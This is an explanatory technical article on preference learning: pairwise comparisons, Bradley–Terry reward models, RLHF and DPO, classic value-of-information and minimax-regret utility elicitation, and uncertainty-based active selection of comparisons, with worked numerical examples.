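# How preference learning moved from adaptively chosen questions to bulk comparison data, and how adaptivity returned

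## Comparisons, reward models and the choices behind a dataset

Preference learning is the branch of machine learning that uses people's choices to estimate what they want. A person picks the better of two options, and after enough picks a statistical model can rank options that nobody has judged. The method became widely known through language models. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, credits it with enabling the success of ChatGPT.

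The way researchers collect these comparisons has changed twice. Early systems questioned one person at a time and chose each question for how informative its answer was likely to be. Developers later trained language assistants on large batches of comparisons that nobody had selected for informativeness. Some adaptivity has since returned in a different form, because developers now often ask for judgments of text that the model in training has just written.

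### Why people compare instead of scoring

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a statistical survey by Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), uses an example from PRISM, a public dataset of human feedback, throughout. A person asks whether the model knows who the South African president is. Flan-T5-XXL answers "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 names Cyril Ramaphosa and adds that political positions can change, so a recent source is worth checking. The person prefers GPT-4's answer. The prompt and the two responses make up the query. The person's choice is the comparison, or the label when it is used as training data.

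Human judges' marks out of 100 suffer from a different kind of noise than their comparisons do. The argument for asking for marks is that a mark can take a hundred values and a comparison only two, and that marks can be sorted into an order afterwards. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) points out that this argument assumes both have the same kind of noise.

*When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (Shah, Parekh and colleagues, 2014) reports seven tasks run on the crowdsourcing site Amazon Mechanical Turk, with 100 people per task. Each person was asked either to give numbers or to say which of two items had the larger number. The researchers then turned the numbers into orderings and counted mistakes. When people estimated distances between cities, 46% of the orderings derived from their numbers were wrong, compared with 17% of the direct comparisons. The median time was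 305 seconds for giving numbers and 84 seconds for comparing. Comparisons had a lower error rate and took less time on all seven tasks.

The margin varied a lot, though. Two of the tasks had no true answer, so the researchers measured disagreement between people instead of error. For advertising taglines, disagreement was 31% with scores and 29% with comparisons; for the relevance of image search results, it was 27% and 22%. These tasks most resemble judging a chatbot's reply, so the accuracy case for comparisons is weaker there than the city distances suggest, although the time savings were more consistent.

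Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, reached a similar view through experiments. They trained simulated robots and Atari-playing agents using human judgments of video clips one or two seconds long, and found that people could give consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores. For the robots, a model that predicted comparisons also worked much better than one that predicted scores, probably because the scale of the rewards varied so much. On Atari, neither approach was consistently better.

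Each comparison carries at most one bit of information. Shah and colleagues showed that under a standard noise model the estimation error shrinks with the number of judgments at the same rate for both methods, so comparisons are more accurate only when their noise is low enough. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, add that with so little information per label, a model can attribute a preference to the wrong feature. In the South African example, the preferred answer was correct, but it was also longer and more cautious, and the label does not show which of these qualities led the judge to choose it. Finer answer scales do not always give the model more to learn from. Lambert, in *Preference Data*, describes early work that let people grade the strength of a preference on an eight-point scale, then reduced the grade to a plain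 "A" or "B" for training. Because each label carries so little information, the choice of which pairs to show the judge matters a good deal.

### From comparisons to scores

A reward model is a model fitted to comparisons that gives every response a score. The link between the two is almost always a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If responses *A* and *B* have scores *r(A)* and *r(B)*, the probability that a person prefers *A* is

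$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

Suppose *A* scores 3 and *B* scores 1. The gap is 2, and *e* to the power of minus 2 is about 0.135. Dividing 1 by 1.135 gives 0.88, so the model predicts that about 88% of judgments will favour *A*. Equal scores give 50%, and a gap of 4 gives 98%. Christiano and colleagues compare this with Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings gives the chance that one beats the other.

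The formula uses only the difference between two scores. Scores of 3 and 1 give the same prediction as scores of 103 and 101, so a reward model's scores have no natural zero, and a score is meaningful only when compared with another score for the same prompt.

Nobody observes the scores directly, so training estimates them from people's choices. It adjusts the scores to make those choices as probable as possible, by maximising the sum, over all comparisons, of the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the chosen response. Choices that the model already predicts well change it little. For the earlier pair with a gap of 2, if the judge picks *A*, as expected, the fitting procedure widens the gap with a weight of 0.12, the probability that the model had assigned to the other outcome. If the judge picks *B*, the procedure narrows the gap with a weight of 0.88, about seven times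 as large.

A surprising answer may also be a mistake, so Christiano and colleagues assumed that a person answers at random 10% of the time, however obvious the choice. The predicted preference then cannot exceed 95%, and the gap of 2 corresponds to about 84% instead of 88%.

### The RLHF pipeline

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) puts these scores to use. Developers first fine-tune a pretrained language model on examples of good answers. They then collect comparisons between model responses and fit the reward model, which is usually itself a language model with a single-number output in place of its last layer. In the final step the policy, meaning the model that produces the responses, answers a large number of prompts; the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. In the form that Liu and colleagues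 give, the algorithm maximises the average of

$$r(x, y) - \tau \, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

for prompts *x* and responses *y*. The KL term (Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the policy π has moved from the fine-tuned model π<sub>ref</sub> at which it started, and τ sets the cost of moving. Without that penalty the policy can drift into territory where the reward model gives high scores to bad answers.

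As the policy drifts during training, the reward model has to score a different population of responses than the one it was trained on. This gap is called distribution shift, and it gives developers a reason to collect comparisons again, from the changed policy.

Direct preference optimization (DPO), a popular shortcut, trains the policy directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) notes that developers typically gather these comparisons before training and leave them fixed, because human feedback is expensive and slow to collect.

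### Four choices behind every comparison

Before a judge compares two responses, someone has chosen the prompt, the model that writes the responses, which two responses to show, and when the judge answers. Each choice can be fixed in advance, made at random, or based on earlier answers.

Of the choices behind a dataset, researchers adapt the prompt least. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, a Google DeepMind paper that compares several modes of collection, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) shuffle 200,000 training prompts once and work through them in order. They list prompt selection as future work.

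The responses may come from the fine-tuned model, the current policy, or different models, as in the PRISM example. This choice of model is the least visible way for earlier answers to influence later queries. *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (2026) formally distinguishes offline from online sampling. In the offline case, every prompt comes from a distribution *d*<sub>0</sub> and every response from the starting policy π<sub>0</sub>. In the online case, the prompts still come from *d*<sub>0</sub>, but the responses in round *t* come from π<sub>t</sub>, a policy shaped by the answers from earlier rounds. The questions therefore change as the model changes, even though nobody selects them to be informative.

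A dataset designer can choose which pair of responses to compare only when a prompt has more than two candidates. Sixteen responses to one prompt make 120 possible pairs, and the designer can draw one at random or look for the one whose comparison would help the reward model most.

When comparisons are collected depends partly on commercial arrangements. Lambert describes contracts under which a data vendor delivers comparisons in weekly batches over about six weeks, while a company whose product already has users can collect preferences during everyday use.

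The common names for modes of collection each describe some of these choices and leave the others open.

| Term | Choice it concerns | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Passive | prompt, pair | Queries go to the judge without regard to where the reward model is uncertain |
| Active | prompt, pair | The learner picks the queries, usually those where its predictions are least certain |
| Batch | time | Many queries go out before anyone uses an answer |
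| Offline | source, time | All comparisons precede policy training, and the source of responses is fixed |
| On-policy | source | The current version of the policy wrote the responses |
| Iterated | source, time | Developers collect a batch, retrain, and sample the next batch from the new policy |
| Online | time | Comparisons arrive throughout training, and the models change as they arrive |

Batch collection can be adaptive, and collection that uses fresh responses from the current policy can be passive. Two of the procedures in Asghari and colleagues' paper illustrate this. Both work with 64 prompts at a time, and for each prompt the current policy writes sixteen responses. The first procedure picks two of the sixteen at random and sends them to the judge (a simulated one in their experiments), so it is on-policy but passive. The second sends the pair whose outcome is most uncertain under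 the reward model. All 64 queries still go out together, and no answer affects another query in the same batch, but the batch is adaptive because the uncertainty depends on the answers to previous batches. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, treat questions asked one at a time as a special case of batches.

Choosing pairs for their informativeness doesn't necessarily make a method adaptive either. Zhao and Jun point to methods that compute in advance which pairs should yield the most information and how often to ask about each, and don't change that plan as answers come in.

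Christiano and colleagues had already varied two of the choices separately in 2017. Their full method selected pairs by how much several reward models disagreed about them, and it collected judgments throughout training. One variant selected pairs at random, and another gathered all its queries at the beginning of training.

Iterated batches lie between offline and online collection. In Asghari and colleagues' version, each round collects 400 batches of 64 comparisons, or 25,600 comparisons. They then train a new reward model and a new policy on everything collected so far. Their online version adjusts both models after every batch of 64.

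Published usage is looser than the table. *Towards a Unified View of Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, notes that "online" and "offline" have no agreed definition in this field, then classes RLHF as online because the reward model scores fresh responses during training. In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) also use "online" for a method whose responses come from the current policy, although its reward model learned from the same fixed comparisons as their offline method. No person answers a new question in either case. *SharedRep-RLHF* (2025) lists Bai and colleagues (2022), from Anthropic, as offline, while Asghari and colleagues cite Bai and colleagues (2022) as online adaptation. Even "on-policy" is used loosely. Lambert reports that in practice it can mean that the responses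 come from the current family of models, not necessarily from its latest version.

A useful way to distinguish methods of gathering judgments is by whether new judgments enter during training and can affect what comes next. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) makes the same distinction, separating comparisons collected beforehand from those that developers can still collect adaptively.

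### A short timeline

- Around 2000: researchers in artificial intelligence build programs that elicit one person's utilities for one decision and choose each question by its value of information, the expected improvement in the decision from learning the answer.
- 2009 to 2013: work on preference elicitation extends to sequential decision problems with an unknown reward function, often on the assumption that the answers are reliable.
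- 2011: two groups, around Riad Akrour and Weiwei Cheng, independently introduce preference-based reinforcement learning. Akrour's group adds active choice of queries the following year.
- 2017: Christiano and colleagues connect human comparisons to deep reinforcement learning in a continuous loop.
- 2019 to 2022: developers carry the method over to language models, and large batches become the usual form of collection.
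- 2023: Rafailov and colleagues publish DPO, which trains a policy directly on a fixed set of comparisons.
- 2024: several groups pair DPO and its relatives with fresh responses from the current policy, some of them with a language model as the judge.
- 2026: Asghari and colleagues combine online collection with the choice of pairs by uncertainty.

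## Choosing a question by its value to a decision

The designers of the programs at the start of that timeline wanted to keep each person's interview short. Decision theorists use numbers called utilities to express how much a person values each possible outcome. Utilities differ from person to person, so a program has to collect them from everyone it advises. Chajewska and Koller (2000), in *Utilities as Random Variables*, report that interviewers covered about ten outcomes an hour in a study of prenatal testing, a decision with 66 realistic outcomes. At that speed, a complete interview would take more than six hours. Practitioners also told them that inconsistent answers became much more common after the first few questions, as people tired.

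Most of those hours would be wasted, because a recommendation usually depends on only some of the utilities. But it is hard to work out which ones before asking.

### What an answer is worth

Suppose a program has to book either a beach holiday (A) or a mountain holiday (B) for a customer. Past bookings suggest a 60% chance that she is mainly a swimmer and a 40% chance that she is mainly a hiker. The table gives the value of each holiday to her, on a scale from 0 to 1.

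| Option | If she is a swimmer (0.6) | If she is a hiker (0.4) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, beach | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.68 |
| B, mountains | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.66 |

If the program doesn't ask, it should book the beach, for an expected value of 0.68. If it asks first and she answers truthfully, it books the beach for a swimmer and the mountains for a hiker, and the expected value is 0.6 × 1.0 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.96. Her answer is worth 0.96 − 0.68 = 0.28. The whole gain comes from the 40% chance that she is a hiker, because asking raises the value of a hiker's holiday from 0.2 to 0.9.

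Now suppose a customer is certainly a swimmer, but is equally likely to prefer surfing or snorkelling. The beach is worth 1.0 to a surfer and 0.7 to a snorkeller, and the mountains are worth 0.5 and 0.3. The program should book the beach, for an expected value of 0.85. If it asks which activity she prefers, it books the beach after either answer, so the expected value stays at 0.85 and the question is worth nothing.

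The question about snorkelling is, however, the more informative of the two. An answer that distinguishes between two equally likely cases carries one bit of information, while an answer that distinguishes between cases with probabilities of 60% and 40% carries about 0.97 bits. A program that picked questions by how much uncertainty they remove would ask the snorkelling question first.

### A method tested on prenatal diagnosis

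Chajewska, Koller and Parr (2000), in *Making Rational Decisions using Adaptive Utility Elicitation*, built an interview procedure around this calculation and used prenatal testing as their test case. A pregnant woman can have an early test (chorionic villus sampling), a later one (amniocentesis) or no test, and once she has the result she can decide whether to end the pregnancy. Both tests raise the risk of miscarriage. The early test raises it more but is more accurate. Each of the 108 possible outcomes combines five things: the test, whether the fetus has Down's syndrome, whether and how the pregnancy ends early, what the woman knows about the fetus, and whether she later has another successful pregnancy.

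Clinicians often applied one set of utilities to every patient and so recommended a test to all women over 35. The researchers found that the best choice depended considerably on how each woman felt about a miscarriage and about having a child with Down's syndrome.

The procedure starts from a prior, a probability distribution over a new patient's possible utilities. Chajewska and Koller describe how to estimate one from a database of utilities from earlier patients. Their model allows for several groups of patients with different typical utilities. The program uses the prior to compute the average utility of every outcome, then finds the strategy with the highest expected utility. A strategy specifies which test to choose and what to do after each result. Average utilities are enough for this step because the expected utility of a strategy is a weighted sum of the utilities of its outcomes.

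The program then chooses a question. Each question is a standard gamble, which asks whether the woman would rather have outcome *o* for certain or a gamble that gives the best possible outcome with probability *s* and the worst one otherwise. The best outcome has utility 1 and the worst has utility 0, so the gamble is worth *s*. If she chooses the certain outcome, her utility for *o* is above *s*. A conventional interviewer repeats the question with different values of *s* until her answer changes, then starts again with the next outcome. This program usually moves to a different outcome after one question.

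To score a possible question, the program computes

$$\mathrm{VOI}(o,s) = P(u_o > s)\,V(p \mid u_o > s) + P(u_o \le s)\,V(p \mid u_o \le s) - V(p)$$

Here *p* is the current distribution over her utilities, *u<sub>o</sub>* is her utility for outcome *o*, and *V* is the expected utility of the best strategy under a given distribution. Each of the first two terms is the expected utility of the best strategy after one possible answer, multiplied by the probability of that answer. The last term subtracts the expected utility the program could achieve without asking. For the first holiday customer, the formula gives 0.6 × 1.0 + 0.4 × 0.9 − 0.68 = 0.28, as before.

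Since *s* can be any number between 0 and 1, there are infinitely many questions to score. Chajewska and colleagues proved that, if the utilities of different outcomes are independent, the best *s* for an outcome is always a point at which two strategies have equal expected utility. They also proved that the number of strategies in contention for any outcome never exceeds the number of nodes in the decision tree. The program can therefore check a short list of questions for each outcome. When utilities are correlated, it uses an approximation.

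After the woman answers, the program removes the part of the distribution that her answer contradicts and recomputes the best strategy. It repeats this until the expected loss of its recommendation falls below a threshold that its designers set in advance. To estimate the loss, it draws many possible sets of utilities from the current distribution, finds the ideal strategy for each, and averages how far the recommendation falls short:

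$$\text{expected loss} = \mathbb{E}_{u \sim p}\big[\,EU(\pi_u, u) - EU(\pi, u)\,\big]$$

where π is the recommended strategy and π<sub>u</sub> is the ideal one for utilities *u*. For the first holiday customer, booking the beach loses nothing if she is a swimmer and 0.7 if she is a hiker, so the expected loss is 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28. This matches the value of her answer, because the expected loss is always equal to the value of learning a person's utilities completely. The program therefore stops when even perfect knowledge would improve the decision by less than the threshold.

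The researchers tested the procedure on the utilities of 51 pregnant women, recorded in an earlier study. They estimated the prior from four-fifths of the women, ran the procedure on the rest, and rotated the groups. They repeated this for every possible age of the mother, since age changes the risk of Down's syndrome. The answers came from the recorded utilities, so no woman took the shortened interview. The ranges in the table cover the different ages.

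| Result | Looser threshold | Tighter threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of questions | 2.3–3.9 | 5.9–9.0 |
| Fewest and most questions | 2 and 16 | 3 and 16 |
| Average utility loss | 0.01–0.04 | 0.001–0.015 |
| Largest utility loss | 0.28 | 0.087 |

These are few questions for a problem with 108 outcomes. An earlier method for the same decision, from *Utility elicitation as a classification problem* (Chajewska, Getoor and colleagues, 1998), needed many more questions and gave no guarantee about the loss. The new questions were also fairly easy to answer. People make most of their mistakes when the gamble is worth about as much to them as the certain outcome. The first question was on average 0.41 away from that point, but the third was only 0.13 away.

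With the looser threshold, however, the recommendation for at least one woman fell short of her best strategy by 0.28, more than a quarter of the distance between the worst outcome and the best. The stopping rule limits the average loss over everyone who might have given the same answers, so it can't rule out a bad result for someone unusual. The prior was also crude. It treated the utilities for different outcomes as independent, because the researchers had data from only 51 women, too few to estimate how those utilities were correlated.

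### Planning several questions ahead

The value-of-information formula scores each question as if it were the last. Chajewska and colleagues accepted this because they considered computing the value of all possible sequences of questions intractable. Boutilier's *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems* (2002) uses a small example to show how much value this shortcut can lose.

Six outcomes are arranged in a ring. A person values two adjacent ones at about 0.95 and the other four at about 0.05, and each of the six adjacent pairs is equally likely to be her favourite. The program can choose any of six risky options, each giving one of two adjacent outcomes with equal probability, or a safe option worth about 0.75.

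Before any questions, a risky option is worth 0.35 on average, so the safe option is best. If the program asks about outcome 6 and learns that she likes it, two pairs remain possible. A risky option that matches one of them is worth 0.95 if that pair is right and 0.5 if the other is, or 0.725 on average, so the safe option is still better. If she dislikes outcome 6, four pairs remain and the best risky option is worth only 0.5. The recommendation is the same after either answer, so the question has no value by the formula. The same is true of every other single question. Boutilier reports that the one-step method asks no questions and recommends the safe option.

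Yet two or three well-chosen questions identify her favourite pair, after which a risky option worth 0.95 is available. That is a gain of 0.20, less 0.04 to 0.06 for the questions at Boutilier's assumed 0.02 each. The stopping rule of 2000 would reveal the problem, since the expected loss here is also 0.20, but the formula could not rank the questions because all of them are tied at zero. *Adaptive questionnaires using bayesian networks*, a mailing-list post, mentions a questionnaire program from 1995 that got around such ties by choosing questions by expected entropy, a measure of remaining uncertainty, whenever value of information did not help.

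Boutilier's own solution treats the whole interview as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a standard model for acting in stages when part of the situation is hidden. The hidden part is the person's utilities, which stay fixed throughout. At every stage the program can ask a question, which costs something and changes only what it knows, or make a recommendation, which ends the interview. The value of holding a distribution *P* over her utilities is

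$$V(P) = \max\Big\{ \max_d EU(d,P),\; \max_q \Big[ -c(q) + \gamma \sum_r \Pr(r \mid q, P)\, V(P_r) \Big] \Big\}$$

The first part is the value of recommending the best option *d* now. The second is the value of asking the best question *q*, which is its cost *c* plus the average value, discounted by γ for delay, of the distributions *P<sub>r</sub>* that would follow each response *r*. Because *V* appears on both sides, the value of a question includes the value of any questions the program might ask next. The interview ends when making a recommendation is worth more than asking any further question.

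The model also allows for wrong answers. If the first holiday customer gives the wrong answer one time in ten, the value of asking her falls from 0.28 to about 0.22. If asking costs 0.25, the question is worth asking only if her answers are reliable.

The equation can't be solved exactly in practice because both the possible utilities and the possible questions vary continuously, so Boutilier approximated the solution in advance. For a problem with four outcomes, the main computation took about 3.3 hours on a computer of the time. The program could then choose each question in a few hundredths of a second. The sample interviews for the ring problem took two and three questions. For the other problems, Boutilier gives no average and says only that the program generally asked few questions. The approximation was loose enough that the program often got stuck in loops or asked pointless questions,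 so the results are better evidence for the formulation than for the software.

### Deciding without a prior

A prior requires data about similar people, and a recommendation based on it can still turn out badly for an unusual person. Wang and Boutilier (2003), in *Incremental Utility Elicitation with the Minimax Regret Decision Criterion*, avoid using probabilities to make the decision. They keep only the set *C* of utilities that are consistent with the answers so far, and choose the option whose worst possible shortfall is smallest:

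$$\mathrm{MMR}(C) = \min_d \, \max_{u \in C} \, \max_{d'} \big[ EU(d',u) - EU(d,u) \big]$$

The shortfall is called regret. In *Constraint-based Optimization and Utility Elicitation using the Minimax Decision Criterion*, Boutilier, Patrascu and colleagues (2006) explain it through an adversary who, after the program chooses, picks the utilities that make that choice look worst.

This rule changes the choice in the first holiday example. If the program books the beach, the worst case is that the customer is a hiker, with a regret of 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7. If it books the mountains, the worst case is that she is a swimmer, with a regret of 1.0 − 0.5 = 0.5. The program therefore books the mountains, which limits her regret to 0.5 whatever she likes, although the beach has the higher expected value if the 60% estimate is right.

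Each answer to a standard gamble raises the lower bound or reduces the upper bound on one utility, so the guaranteed regret never rises. The program keeps asking until the guarantee is good enough. Wang and Boutilier first chose the question whose less helpful answer would reduce the guaranteed regret most. That rule is as cautious as the decision rule, but it stalled after at most five questions, with an average guarantee of only 0.8, because soon every question had at least one possible answer that would not reduce the regret. The most successful rule weighted the two answers by their probabilities, assuming that every utility within the current bounds was equally likely. This distribution affects only the choice of questions, so if it is wrong, the interview may take longer but the guarantee still holds.

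They tested this on a simulated bidder at auctions for three goods, with 27 possible sets of bids and eight outcomes, over 40 runs. After 5 questions, the recommendation was on average within 10% of the best one. After 20, it was close to perfect, although the program could guarantee only that the regret was below 0.1. Random questions did reasonably well on this problem but clearly worse on one with four goods and 16 outcomes, so choosing questions carefully helped more on the larger problem. A good prior also helped. In a flight-booking test where they gave the program a rough description of the simulated travellers' tastes, it found the best flight within four questions in every run.

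Boutilier and colleagues applied minimax regret to much larger problems. One was choosing a rental car from almost 62 billion possible combinations of 26 attributes. They made it manageable by assuming that a person's utility for a car is a sum of 36 smaller utilities, each depending on at most five attributes. With simulated customers, 80 questions reduced the worst-case regret from 18% of the best car's utility to under 2%, and 160 brought it almost to zero. In a house-buying problem with 160 unknown utilities, about 120 questions reduced it from 40% to under 5%. Few people would answer 120 questions to rent a car, but Boutilier and colleagues consider such numbers reasonable for high-stakes choices.

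Their comparison of ways to choose questions shows the snorkelling problem on a larger scale. One strategy always asked about the utility with the widest gap between its bounds. This is the most direct way to reduce uncertainty and has the best theoretical guarantee, but in the car-rental test it performed much worse than a strategy that asked only about the currently recommended car and the car the adversary would choose against it. The widest-gap strategy used questions on features of cars that nobody could rent.

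The same paper proposes a version for direct comparisons. The program would show the customer those two cars and ask which she prefers. If she prefers the recommended car, her answer rules out the utilities that produce the worst case. The researchers expected this to work well but did not test it.

### Which assumptions hold for open-ended text

All these methods assume that one person answers for herself and that her answer arrives before the program chooses its next question. They also assume that the program has one decision to make, among options with known consequences, and that the outcomes are either few or described by a fixed list of attributes. Collecting comparisons for a language assistant violates all of these assumptions, but some matter more than others.

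Waiting for each answer is the easiest to give up, because a program can adapt between batches instead. But questions within a batch can overlap. The two highest-scoring questions may concern the same uncertainty, and answering one may leave the other with no value. When a data vendor delivers comparisons weekly, as Lambert describes, thousands of them could overlap in this way.

The method can also extend beyond one person. Chajewska and Koller's prior already describes a population with distinct groups, so one member's answer could inform the estimates for others in the same group. A standard reward model goes further and fits a single set of scores to everyone's comparisons. It therefore cannot estimate what a particular person wants, and disagreement between judges becomes hard to distinguish from error.

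The assumption about outcomes fails more seriously. The rental cars show that a large number of outcomes can be manageable, but Boutilier and colleagues knew in advance which attributes of a car to combine. *Adaptive Elicitation of Preferences under Uncertainty in Sequential Decision Making Problems* (Benabbou and Perny, 2017) handles decision trees with too many possible plans to list, by asking questions during the search and discarding plans as the answers arrive. It still requires every final outcome and its probability to be known. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), there are about 10<sup>47</sup> possible replies of just ten tokens, and nobody has a list of attributes whose values add up to the quality of a reply. An ordinary reward model needs no such list, but it gives only one score per response, while the value-of-information formula needs the probability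 of each score a person might plausibly give.

The hardest assumption to replace is that there is a single, known decision. Boutilier considers the extension to several decisions straightforward, provided that someone can list them. In RLHF, the comparisons help train a policy that will answer prompts nobody has seen yet. The value of a comparison is how much it improves that policy, and computing this directly would require training the policy once for each possible answer to each possible question. In the setup of Asghari and colleagues, 64 prompts with sixteen responses each give 7,680 possible pairs. With two possible answers per pair, scoring the questions for a single batch of labels would take 15,360 training runs, even looking only one question ahead. Researchers who kept choosing their questions therefore turned to signals that take less computation, such as how much several reward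 models disagree about a pair. These signals measure uncertainty, but not whether the answer would change what the policy does.

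## Choosing a comparison by the model's uncertainty

The use of disagreement between reward models to choose comparisons comes from active learning, the branch of machine learning in which a model picks the examples people will label. Each question depends on the answers so far, as in the early interview programs, but an active learner scores each one by how much its answer would reduce the model's uncertainty.

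In *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011) give reasons for leaving the decision out besides the computation it requires. The people training a model may not know in advance what it will have to predict or which mistakes will matter, or they may want it to do well by several standards at once. All of this is true of a reward model. The drawback of leaving the decision out is the snorkelling problem from the holiday example, where the more informative question was worth nothing.

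Leaving the decision out also has an advantage, because a program that maximises information will start asking even when the value-of-information formula rates every question at zero, as it did in Boutilier's ring of six outcomes. There, asking about outcome 6 is worth 0.92 bits, because it separates two of the six possible favourite pairs from the other four. Houlsby and colleagues also cite theoretical results showing that, when the goal is information, choosing one question at a time can come close to the best possible plan.

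### Uncertainty that an answer can remove

A reward model's prediction of which of two responses a judge will prefer can be uncertain because the model was trained on too few comparisons. Statisticians call this epistemic uncertainty, and more labels reduce it. The prediction can also be uncertain because the responses are equally good and judges choose almost at random. More labels won't make those choices more predictable, so only epistemic uncertainty is a reason to ask a judge to compare the responses.

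An ensemble helps to tell the two apart. It consists of several reward models that started from different random points or learned from different samples of the comparisons. The models tend to agree where the labels determine the prediction, and they can differ elsewhere. Suppose three models each predict the probability that a judge will prefer the first response in a pair.

| Pair | Predictions | Predictive entropy | Variance | Mutual information |
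|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split | 0.9, 0.5, 0.1 | 1 bit | 0.107 | 0.35 bits |
| Tied | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 1 bit | 0 | 0 |

Predictive entropy measures how unpredictable the answer is. For a probability *p* it equals

$$h(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

which is 1 bit when *p* is 0.5 and falls to zero as *p* approaches 0 or 1. The average prediction is 0.5 for both pairs, so entropy rates them equally. Houlsby and colleagues describe what goes wrong as a result: a learner that maximises entropy can return again and again to examples whose labels are simply noisy. Some robotics researchers have instead averaged the entropies of the individual predictions. That is worse in this example, because it gives 0.65 bits for the split pair and 1 bit for the tied pair.

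Ensemble variance is the average squared distance of the predictions from their mean. For the split pair it is (0.4² + 0² + 0.4²) / 3, or 0.107. For the tied pair it is zero, because every model gives the judge a 0.5 probability of choosing either option.

Mutual information measures how much the answer is expected to reveal about which model is right. Houlsby and colleagues compute it as

$$I(\theta; y \mid x, D) = H[y \mid x, D] - \mathbb{E}_{\theta}\, H[y \mid x, \theta]$$

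where *x* is the pair, *y* the judge's answer, *D* the comparisons so far and θ the parameters of the reward model. The first term is the entropy of the average prediction, and the second is the average entropy of the individual predictions. For the split pair this is 1 − 0.65 = 0.35 bits. The score is high when the models are unsure as a group but each is confident on its own.

Calculating how each answer would change the probabilities gives the same result. Before the question, each of the three models is equally likely to be right, so the uncertainty is 1.58 bits. If the judge picks the first response, Bayes' rule changes the three probabilities to 0.60, 0.33 and 0.07, which leaves 1.23 bits. If the judge picks the second, the same probabilities apply in reverse order, which also leaves 1.23 bits. For the tied pair, all three probabilities stay at one third whichever response the judge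 picks.

This second route requires updating the models for every possible answer to every candidate question, while the formula needs only the current models' predictions. Avoiding those updates made mutual information practical for complicated models, and Houlsby and colleagues named the resulting rule BALD, for Bayesian active learning by disagreement.

Variance and mutual information often select the same pairs, but they differ when a model is confident. If two models predict 0.99 and 0.80, their predictions have the same variance as predictions of 0.60 and 0.41. The mutual information is 0.083 bits for the first two predictions and 0.026 for the others, because an unexpected answer would be strong evidence against the model that was almost certain.

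Variance also depends on whether each model contributes a probability or a vote. *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Shin, Dragan and Brown, 2023) uses votes. If a fraction *p* of the models favours the first response, the variance is *p*(1 − *p*). With three models, this can only be 0 or 0.22. Predicted probabilities of 0.55, 0.55 and 0.45 therefore get the highest possible score, although the models hardly disagree.

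All these scores assume that each answer arrives before the next choice. *BatchBALD* (2019) notes that BALD was meant for choosing one example at a time and retraining immediately, which is too slow for large neural networks, so practitioners usually take the examples with the highest individual scores. Adding those scores ignores any overlap between the questions. If two judges independently answer the question about the split pair, the scores sum to 0.71 bits, but the two answers together provide only 0.57 bits.

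### Linear rewards and the features that differ

When the reward is linear, a formula shows directly which comparisons are informative. Suppose a response's score is a weighted sum of its features, and the unknown weights are what the comparisons should reveal. Liu and colleagues give the Fisher information of a query *q*, a standard measure of how precisely an answer can pin down unknown parameters:

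$$I(q) = p(1-p)\,\Delta\phi\,\Delta\phi^{\top}$$

Here Δφ lists the differences between the two responses' features, and *p* is the probability that the judge prefers the first response. The outer product ΔφΔφ<sup>⊤</sup> is a table of each entry in that list multiplied by every entry, including itself.

Suppose there are two features, the number of correct facts and the number of caveats. The current estimate gives each fact a weight of 1 and each caveat a weight of 0.5.

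| Pair | Difference in facts, caveats | *p* | *p*(1 − *p*) | Information about facts | Information about caveats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical responses | 0, 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| One more fact against two more caveats | 1, −2 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| Four more facts | 4, 0 | 0.98 | 0.018 | 0.28 | 0 |

The factor *p*(1 − *p*) is largest when the judge is equally likely to choose either response, but the information also depends on how much the responses' features differ. Comparing identical responses gives no information because there are no feature differences to multiply. A near tie between different responses is useful because the answer shows how the judge trades facts against caveats. The judge's choice in the last pair is almost certain, yet that pair is slightly more informative about facts than the trade-off pair because its responses differ so much.

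Houlsby and colleagues' method treats identical responses in the same way without a list of features. It describes the possible scores with a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions. If *k*(*A*, *B*) measures how closely the scores of *A* and *B* are related, the uncertainty about the difference between them is *k*(*A*, *A*) + *k*(*B*, *B*) − 2*k*(*A*, *B*), which is zero when *A* and *B* are the same.

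A D-optimal design chooses the set of queries that maximises the log determinant of their summed information tables. A larger determinant means that a smaller range of weights is consistent with the answers. In the example, one comparison always gives a determinant of zero. Asking whether people prefer one more fact or two more caveats can reveal their relative worth, but not the worth of either, and repeating the question ten times leaves the determinant at zero. Adding the pair with four more facts raises it to 0.28. Because this criterion scores the set as a whole, it avoids much of the overlap that comes from picking the queries with the highest individual scores.

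The weakness is that *p* depends on the weights that the researchers are trying to estimate, so they have to use their current estimate. Liu and colleagues say that nobody has fully studied how good such approximations are when the reward model is a deep network.

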